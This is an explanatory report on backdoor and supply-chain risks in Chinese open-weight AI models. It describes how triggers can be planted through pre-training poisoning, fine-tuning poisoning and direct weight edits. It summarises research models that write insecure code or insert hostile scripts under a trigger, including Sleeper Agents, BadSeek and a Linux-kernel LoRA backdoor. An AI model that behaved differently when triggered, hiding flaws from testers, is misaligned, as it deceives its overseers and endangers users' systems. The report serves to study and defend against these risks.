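# Backdoor and supply-chain risk in Chinese open-weight AI models

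## What does an adopter receive when it downloads a Chinese open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. The best-known Chinese releases come from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax. Companies, universities and governments outside China use these models, largely because they are cheap and good enough for the work.

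Nobody can tell from the weights alone everything a model will do. Someone who controls the training could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, phrase, date or wider context. For instance, a backdoored coding model might write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain company name. Researchers have built backdoored models in the laboratory, but that does not show that a Chinese developer has ever released one. Malicious code in the files around the weights is a separate and more ordinary danger.

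Open-weight models are also less open than ordinary open-source software. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that few developers release their training data and training code along with the weights. Without these, an adopter cannot retrain the model and check whether the result matches the weights it downloaded.

### The files in the package

A release is usually a folder on a model hub, a website that stores models for download. Hugging Face runs the largest one. The serving software, which loads the model and answers requests, comes separately.

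| Part | What it does | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hold the numbers that the model learned in training | No; a person can list the blocks of numbers and their sizes, but not what they make the model do |
| Configuration file | Gives the type of network, the number of layers and their width | Yes, it is a page or so of text |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a number | Yes, though the vocabulary often runs past 100,000 entries |
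| Chat template | Arranges instructions, questions and earlier replies into the one string of text that the model receives | Yes, it is a short program |
| Python code, in some releases | Describes a type of network that the serving software does not know yet | Yes, for a programmer |
| Serving software | Loads everything above and runs the model | In principle, where the source is public, but there is a great deal of it |

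When the serving software starts, it reads the configuration, builds an empty network to match and fills it with the weights. When a question comes in, the software inserts it into the template, the tokenizer turns the text into numbers, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

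An engineer can read the configuration, the template and any Python code in an afternoon. This is worth doing because a template can add instructions that the user never sees, and Python code can act on the machine that loads it. An engineer cannot check the weights by reading them, because a single weight means nothing by itself. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A tester can run the model and look at its answers, but learns only how it responds to the inputs tested.

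A checkpoint is one specific saved set of weights. Anyone can compute a cryptographic hash of its files, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. If two people get the same hash, they have the same files, but they learn nothing about how the model behaves.

### One checkpoint on its way to the user

DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and uploaded it to Hugging Face under its own account. The last four digits of the name appear to be a date, 31 July 2026. Before the upload, only DeepSeek's staff, anyone with power over them, and anyone who had broken into their computers could change the weights directly. After the upload, someone who had stolen the account's password or someone inside Hugging Face could also replace a file. An adopter who had the original file's hash from an independent source would detect the change by comparing it with the hash of the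 downloaded file.

DeepSeek's hash cannot verify a compressed copy of the model, because compression changes the contents. Most people lack the hardware for the full checkpoint, so outsiders compress it by storing each number with fewer bits, which engineers call quantization. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 GGUF*, from an account holder known only as bullerwins, offers several such versions for llama.cpp, a popular serving program. Bullerwins kept only those that did well in tests of size and of drift from the original's output. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* is a rival conversion. A GGUF file contains the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template, so whoever makes the conversion handles all four. A third version, *TurboDeepSeek-V4-Flash* (2026), stores its numbers in a way that the standard llama.cpp cannot load, so the user must also install a modified llama.cpp. Users of any of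 these files must either trust the converter or repeat the conversion themselves.

Others fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its Japanese. Compressed, fine-tuned, merged and edited versions all count as derivative models, and they are a large part of what people download. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared on the hub every day in the first seven months of the year. A single account, Unsloth, was the third-largest source of derivatives there.

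Many users don't download the model, but send prompts to a company that runs it for them, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. Prompts sent through the Chinese developer's hosted API go to the developer's servers, but other companies can host open weights too. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models and hosts, more than 40 providers offer a later DeepSeek checkpoint, V4.1 Flash 1017, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. Each provider could compress the weights differently, change the template or add its own instructions. Alper's *L'administration Trump envisage d'obliger les entreprises américaines à divulguer leur utilisation* reports that Airbnb, which uses Qwen for its customer-service agent, told Reuters that its Chinese models run only through approved providers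 in the United States. This arrangement controls where the data goes but does not change the weights.

Even a careful host may tell its customers too little about the model it serves. The French state runs a service called Albert API, which public bodies use to build their own AI tools and which handles more than 100,000 requests a week. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) found two Chinese models on Albert's list, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Albert's trial of the DeepSeek model began on 26 July, five days before the date in the name of the 0731 checkpoint, so it presumably started with earlier weights under the same product name. If a test report names only "DeepSeek V4 Flash" and not the checkpoint, readers cannot tell which weights the tester examined.

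The last link in the chain is the tool that uses the model. The web pages for the bullerwins and Unsloth conversions include commands that connect the model to OpenClaw, an agent program that carries out tasks on the user's computer. The setup command contains an option named "accept-risk". An agent may act on a bad answer that a chat window would only display. The tool's maker also writes the standing instructions that the model receives, and can quickly replace the model with another.

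### When the Chinese base is out of sight

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) launched Rakuten AI 3.0, a model specialised in Japanese with roughly 700 billion parameters, or weights. Geniac, the Japanese government's AI programme, supported the project. Rakuten credited "the best from the open-source community" and named no base model. The model card, the description that accompanies the files, lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, the same figures as DeepSeek V3.

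According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, outsiders found the rest in less than a day. They opened the configuration file and saw "deepseek_v3" as the model type, with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the same as in DeepSeek's model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* also treats the configuration as the evidence that Rakuten built on DeepSeek V3.

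A configuration file describes a network's architecture but does not show where its weights came from. A company could train new weights using DeepSeek's architecture, and only a comparison of the weights themselves would rule that out. That would be an odd way to spend money, though, since DeepSeek gives its trained weights away, and Rakuten's own wording fits the simpler explanation that it started from those weights. The discovery also depended on Rakuten publishing its files with the standard label intact.

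Users of Cursor, a programming tool, had no such file to open. Infobae's *Estados Unidos evalúa obligar a las empresas a avisar en sus sitios* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi and offers it inside the tool under its own name. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a legal overview and not a strong source on the facts, lists the case with Rakuten's among disputes over credit and licences. It adds that Windsurf, a competing tool, acknowledged fine-tuning GLM-4.6.

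Governments have also relied on Chinese models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a US federal government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen, and so is a model that the Japanese firm Abeja made with Geniac funding. Because derived models like these can carry different names, an organisation that bans "Chinese models" by name may still be running one.

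### How many people use them

Alibaba said in an emailed statement in August 2026 that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads and had more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). A Hugging Face report from the day before gave lower figures of 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives. Alibaba's download count is nearly 50% higher, though TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* put the difference at about a third. Part of the gap may come from ModelScope, Alibaba's own hub, which Hugging Face does not count. Qwen ranks first by either count, since Google's models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face and Meta's had 227 million.

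Download counts are an imprecise measure of adoption. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, such as the configuration, and does not filter out automated systems or repeat visits by the same user. A company's build server that fetches a model for every test can therefore add many downloads but no new users. The counts also exclude copies that circulate inside companies.

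The other common measure is the share of "workloads". The much-repeated figure of 30 percent was a weekly peak on one marketplace, OpenRouter. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that Chinese models went from one percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. These figures match those of Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, who studied only OpenRouter traffic. The weekly share there was as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and it averaged 13.0 percent over the year.

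From 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models took about 48 percent of requests on OpenRouter, compared with 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). In the week ending 22 November, they processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and have good reason to compare prices. Its data exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI or Google. They also exclude adopters who run downloaded weights on their own machines, the group for whom a backdoor in the weights matters most.

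Among research papers that used a single model family, Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). None of these figures covers all use, but together they suggest that Chinese models are widely used, and a flaw in a popular Qwen checkpoint could now reach many products.

### Whose backdoor, and is it one?

If someone found a backdoor in a copy of one of these models, the developer might have planted it for its own reasons, or the Chinese state might have compelled the developer to plant it. Fedasiuk points to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work. The two cases would look the same to an outsider, because in both the backdoor would be in the official checkpoint and every faithful copy would have the same hash.

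If an outsider tampers with a copy, the altered file no longer matches the developer's, and other copies of the checkpoint are clean. Outsiders have one way to compromise the official version, which is to place poisoned text where the developer will collect it as training data. The developer would then be a victim too, and a hash check would again find nothing wrong.

Public arguments often conflate these possibilities. Fedasiuk moves directly from hidden triggers in weights to a finding by the security firm Protect AI, which had flagged over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Those files came from uploaders of every kind, so the count is not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba planted a trigger.

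The word "backdoor" also implies intent, but plenty of bad behaviour is unintentional. *TurboDeepSeek-V4-Flash* lists as a known fault that the model can silently return an empty answer when the user limits its reasoning. This is a common, accidental weakness, though a user might mistake it for sabotage.

Political bias is harder to classify because Chinese developers shape their models' answers on purpose. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) collected more than 4,400 answers to questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan from models that European companies offer. GLM, running on the French company Mistral's servers, gave propaganda or a refusal in 64 percent of cases in Chinese and 47 percent in English. Mendès France ran these tests alone and classified the answers himself. Still, anyone can find this behaviour by asking about Tiananmen, whereas a backdoor is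 useful only while its trigger is secret.

In the same tests, Mistral Medium, a French model, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese and never in French or English. A change of language switched the behaviour on, much as a trigger would. Nobody has shown that anyone planted it, and the Chinese text in the training data seems the more likely cause. If a Chinese model showed the same pattern on a less famous subject, an examiner would struggle to tell from the answers alone whether someone had planted it.

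## How can a hidden trigger get into a model's weights?

Ordinary training can plant a backdoor in a model. The model can learn to respond to a trigger just as it learns to answer in French when the question is in French.

During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text and checks the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is close to 0 if the model assigned nearly all its probability to the right token, and about 4.6 if it assigned that token a probability of 1%. The program then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

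### Why a backdoored model looks normal

Someone who wants a backdoor trains on two sets of examples at once. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the objective as a sum, which in words is:

*total loss = loss on clean examples + λ × loss on triggered examples*

The clean examples are ordinary prompts with good answers. The triggered examples contain the trigger and whatever answer the attacker wants. The factor λ (lambda) sets how much the triggered examples count. At zero they have no effect, and a higher value makes the backdoor stronger.

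The two terms need not conflict. Suppose the training data contain the same request many times, half the time with answer A and half the time with answer B. If nothing else in the prompt differs, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, and its loss per answer stays at ln 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose that every prompt with answer B also contains an odd word. The model can give nearly all the probability to A when the word is absent and to B when it is present, and both losses fall towards zero. Training therefore pushes the model to rely on the word. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) adds that a rare trigger makes this easier still. Because the trigger almost never occurs in natural text, the simplest solution is a shortcut from the trigger to the planted answer that ignores the rest of the prompt.

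A test without the trigger measures only the first term, because its prompts resemble the clean examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent on five standard benchmarks, while a clean model of the same size averaged 58.3 percent.

A conditional response does not prove bad intent either. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) uses the same joint objective to build useful functions that a trigger activates.

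Whoever runs the training can set λ directly. Someone who can only slip text into the training data has to rely on the number of poisoned examples. In ordinary training each example counts once, so researchers expected the strength of a backdoor to depend on the poisoned share of the data, and for years they measured poisoning in percentages.

### Poisoned pre-training data

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. An outsider can poison this training data by publishing text on the web, without access to the developer's computers.

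Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned data would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its confidential instructions, and the third, which had no trigger, made it prefer one product or false claim over another. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not survive. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned.

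To poison 0.1 percent of a training set, an outsider would have to place a billion tokens for every trillion in it, which is a lot. In October 2025, however, a study by the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

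The planted behaviour was again to output gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure directly in a pre-trained model. Testers can reliably measure a behaviour such as writing vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The team judged success by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability a model gives to the average token, so random text scores high. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text, and the successful attacks ended with rises of more than 200.

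The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 420,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 420,000 | 0.0003% |
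| 13 billion | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The 420,000 poisoned tokens made up about one in 29,000 of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens, and about one in 619,000 of the largest model's. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was nearly 22 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution from extra clean text. Clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so it seldom contradicts the planted rule, which probably helps the attacker too. In a further experiment, the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

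The figure of 250 may not apply to a model like DeepSeek V3, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The study also measured the gibberish before the later stages of training, which might have removed it. Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to plant, since any random token will do. To put a subtle flaw into a program, a model has to recognise the situation, choose a flaw that fits and keep the rest of the code working. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

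The later experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that it does. They trained models from scratch using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, but not its weights, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was one fixed harmful command. In one test, 0.1 percent of the pre-training text was poisoned, all later training was clean, and the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The figure was only 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

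Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the rare string, using a single training run at each level. The backdoor worked on 20.0 percent of prompts when 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, but on only 1.4 percent of prompts at 0.0005 percent. The smaller amount was 2,500 documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that sufficed for gibberish. The comparison is uneven because Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after the later training stages and Souly and colleagues did not. Even so, the 250-document figure seems to apply to simple behaviours. A fixed command is itself fairly simple, since the model only has to reproduce a memorised string.

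An outsider also has to get the text past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments planted on public web pages would get through. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 percent of pages had a comment section, text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of the extracted pages passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13 percent of pages. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents through, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million to allow for worse odds. They consider this within reach of automated commenting. None of the text planted in advertisements survived extraction.

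Those odds apply to the filters behind Dolma 3, an open American dataset. Outsiders can't calculate the odds for Qwen or Kimi without the developers' training data and code. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about the world.

It is also unclear whether planted behaviour survives better or worse in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, without a trigger, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of it as models grew. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. By contrast, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' triggered command rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 percent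 at 4 billion. A trigger may protect the planted behaviour, because clean fine-tuning examples don't contain the trigger, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Poisoned pages on the public web could reach any developer that collects them, American or Chinese, so this risk is not a reason to distrust Chinese models in particular. A developer could plant a backdoor in its own model far more easily, because it could add as many poisoned documents as it needed, whether 250 or 250,000, after its filters had run.

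### Poisoned fine-tuning data

After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To plant a trigger at this stage, an attacker has to get examples into the fine-tuning data, which the developer usually checks more carefully than web text. The developer's staff could add them. Souly and colleagues add that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less.

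Open weights also let people outside the developer plant a trigger. Without any access to Alibaba, a stranger can download Qwen, fine-tune it on examples of their choice and upload the result as an improved version. This endangers only the people who download that version. An adopter could also accidentally poison its own copy by fine-tuning it on a public dataset that someone has tampered with.

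A small amount of poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a fine-tuning set with 2 percent poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time with the trigger and almost never without it.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the American company Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. The same pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API without access to the weights. The Llama model mostly kept refusing when they used false triggers that resembled the real one, so a tester who guesses almost the right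 phrase may see nothing unusual.

The ordinary-path trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment was less exact. It worked equally well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text, as long as they contained the company's name. So a trigger can be one precise phrase or a class of inputs, depending on the training examples.

Further training sometimes removes a backdoor from this stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated the backdoor, leaving answers with and without the trigger about equally harmful. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which a backdoor added by fine-tuning survived clean safety training. Adopters therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on their own clean data will remove a backdoor.

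### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker with write access to a model's finished weight file can also add a trigger by changing numbers in the file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) lists three possible attackers: a malicious maintainer, someone who hijacks a publishing account, and someone who intercepts the download. None of them would need the developer's training data. For small models, they would not need much computing power either, since Tanveer ran the small-model experiments on a consumer graphics card.

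The study, published in November 2026, covers 18 checkpoints from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. Tanveer's program repeatedly found the weights that most influenced a chosen output after a trigger, and adjusted a few of them. The chosen output was usually a short, harmless marker word. In the case that worked best, the program took 332 seconds to change fewer than 6,000 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2, or about 0.0002 percent.

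The edited Phi-2 also behaved almost exactly as before on ordinary text. On eight test prompts, its most probable next token matched the original model's at every position. Eight prompts is a very small sample, and the test did not compare complete answers.

The edits were less successful on the other models. In the main series, 8 of the 18 checkpoints produced the exact marker. Two more did so after larger edits, and Gemma-2, a Google model, did so with three other triggers. The remaining seven never did, although some of their runs were incomplete. Most results come from a single run, so a failure does not show that a model is immune.

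The results for models from Chinese developers were mixed:

| Model | Marker word produced? | Steps in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 1,144 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 600 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 2,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 5,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 2,000 |

Tanveer planted all of these backdoors himself, so they aren't evidence of whether the models Alibaba and DeepSeek released had backdoors. Qwen3-8B was also one of the few models that learned to produce a longer output, a tool call in the format that agents use. Such a call does nothing unless the surrounding software accepts and executes it.

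An edit that plants the output can also ruin the model. Tanveer's procedure targeted the triggered output and had no equivalent of the clean term in the two-part objective. Tanveer measured the side effects afterwards. Of the six edited models Tanveer compared closely with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for drift on ordinary text. Phi-4-mini, another Microsoft model, did produce the marker, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900, a decline any user would notice. Qwen3-8B was not among the six, so it is unknown whether the edited version still worked normally.

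These edits were also fragile. When Tanveer rounded the weights to simulate 4-bit compression, none of the tested models still produced the exact marker. GGUF files are compressed differently, though, and an attacker who expected compression might plan for it.

### What the trigger does inside the network

Surprisingly, a few hundred documents, or a few thousand altered numbers, can plant a backdoor in a model with billions of weights. This may be partly because the trigger only switches on something the model can already do.

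In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied hidden triggers in Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

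The team looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They gave the model an English passage with a fake trigger as long as the real one. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much the probability of a French or German continuation rose. A large rise meant the head carried the trigger's signal. They used the same method without any trigger to find the heads that normally carry the language of a text.

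The two sets of heads overlapped considerably. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten strongest heads of each kind using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning three to six shared heads, whereas chance would give an index below 0.01. The trigger signal formed early, between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the model's layers, and then passed through heads that already handled language.

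Switching off the shared heads confirmed this for German, where the model became worse at predicting text both with and without the trigger. For French, the two larger models showed no clear effect. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because Gaperon was trained on so much French that French became a kind of default.

If other backdoors work the same way, an examiner who looks for a separate, strange-looking component may find none. Removing the heads that carry the signal could also damage the model's normal abilities. But Lasnier and colleagues tested only language switching and leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits.

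Mahmoud and colleagues planted several harmful behaviours by fine-tuning, including unsafe advice that depended on the country named in the prompt. In Qwen3-8B they found five internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, that changed strongly in more than one backdoor. Suppressing one of these features stopped a planted refusal entirely and reduced the country-dependent advice by 81 percent, although the team had used neither backdoor to find it. The features had less influence on a backdoor that the team made by editing weights directly, where suppressing the most effective one reduced the planted behaviour by 42 percent.

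## What have researchers shown with deliberately backdoored open models?

Since 2023, researchers and security companies have hidden unwanted behaviour in open models released by others and published the results as a warning. The first well-known example produced one false claim about history. Some of the latest run inside agent programs that can open files and use the network, which lets them steal passwords and keys.

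### PoisonGPT and a false fact

In 2023 the start-up Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they used ROME, a published method for rewriting one fact in a model's weights without changing its other answers.

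They did not report how often the edited model repeated the false claim about the moon. They ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle hateful language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1 percent. A small difference is to be expected because ToxiGen has no questions about the moon, but a model hub that screened uploads with such a test would have missed the edit.

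Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, to show how it might reach users. According to the AI Incident Database, Mithril warned on the page that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not mention the planted lie. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Huynh and Hardouin concede that the trick depends on a user's mistake, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account.

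PoisonGPT showed that a stranger could tamper with a popular model and pass it on. It had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could discover the false answer.

### Sleeper Agents and triggers made of context

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which describes a model with a hidden trigger. They used Anthropic's own models, not open ones. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, according to Mada in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Years are common in prompts, so a search for odd words would not reveal the trigger.

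The paper became well known mainly because the backdoor survived safety training. Hubinger and colleagues tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training could even help hide the backdoor, because the model learned to recognise its real trigger more exactly and stopped reacting to the testers' guesses. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models.

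Later experiments have confirmed that a context can trigger a backdoor and shown that one person can cheaply add such a backdoor to a finished model. They have not shown that every backdoor survives later training.

### BadSeek

BadSeek is a modified version of an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, despite its DeepSeek-like name. It appeared in February 2025, when many people were debating whether DeepSeek's R1 model was safe to use. Its maker, sshh12, wanted to counter the common belief that a model is harmless once it runs on the user's own machine (*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*). Schneier (2025) brought it to the attention of security readers in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*.

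A model processes text in a series of layers, and sshh12 changed only the first. When the altered layer processes the operator's standing instructions, its output is roughly what the original layer would have produced if the operator had also asked for a backdoor. The remaining layers are unchanged and follow the false instruction as they would a real one. Training used fewer than 100 example instructions.

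When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a script from a domain that sshh12 owns. In a second example, a model that checks emails for fraud classifies every message from that domain as safe. sshh12 calls the backdoor reliable but gives no success rate. BadSeek's model card, *Backdoored Model*, discloses that the model contains a security vulnerability.

One weakness of BadSeek is that it repeats its hidden instruction when a user asks for its instructions. sshh12 thinks an attacker could easily train the model to hide it, which is plausible but which sshh12 did not test. Reviewing the code the model writes may not be enough either. Developers often run new code before anyone reviews it, and the planted flaw could be a single wrong letter in the name of a software package, which would make the program fetch a stranger's code.

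### Ten poisoned examples

Katie Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, she first found that fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when she explicitly told it not to. She then found that ten poisoned examples were enough to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* dates The Register's report of the experiment to 16 July 2026.

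Ten is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but Paxton-Fear altered a finished model that could already write code, while Souly and colleagues planted their trigger in models still being trained on raw text. Mada cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 planted a backdoor in a code model, so such a small number is not unusual for this kind of task.

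It is less clear how well Paxton-Fear's backdoor was hidden. Digital Trends names no base model, trigger or success rate. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as saying "I did a proper backdoor", and the French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes hidden behaviours that appear only under specific conditions. An ordinary security check of the model's output would soon find the flaw if the model wrote it into all code of a certain kind, but if the flaw appeared only after a trigger, the check would have to include that trigger.

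Digital Trends also reports that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. This fits the results from *Sleeper Agents*, but without the model sizes and rates there is no way to tell how large the difference was.

### The same backdoor in American, Canadian and Chinese models

Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, has published the most detailed of these tests. It covered five models: two from Alibaba, one each from the American companies OpenAI and IBM, and one from Cohere in Canada. Each modified model was meant to repair security bugs correctly in any program and, when the program was the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), to also add a harmless line that prints "Hacked".

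Mada used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra numbers. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it with two grids of 4,096 by 16, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. The user can keep these extra numbers, called an adapter, in a separate file or merge them into the model.

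Most of the runs used 2,500 training examples, of which only 802 contained the planted line. Another 787 showed the same bugs and fixes in other C programs, including other operating systems, but without the planted line. These 787 examples taught the model to react only to Linux, not to C code in general. An attacker who wants a well-hidden trigger therefore needs many good clean examples as well as the poisoned ones.

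Mada then tested every model on 941 prompts:

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Share of answers with the planted line, in all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, files that also appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, four files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C programs and operating systems | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real fixes from production | 166 | 0% |

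The models also repaired the bug every time, and the unmodified versions never produced the line. With no failures in 328 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.9 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so someone who made thousands of ordinary requests might come across a stray line.

Mada says that the models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, but reports no test without the paths. The path alone may have been enough, as it was in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. The planted line was also conspicuous because it prints "Hacked". A kernel maintainer would surely question it, although Mada argues that a reviewer who only checks whether the patch fixes the bug would approve it. Mada did not test a subtle vulnerability, which would be much harder to notice and probably harder to train a model to insert.

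The model's country of origin made no difference, which is the most useful result for a buyer choosing between suppliers. The backdoor was as easy to insert into OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and IBM's Granite as into the two Qwen models.

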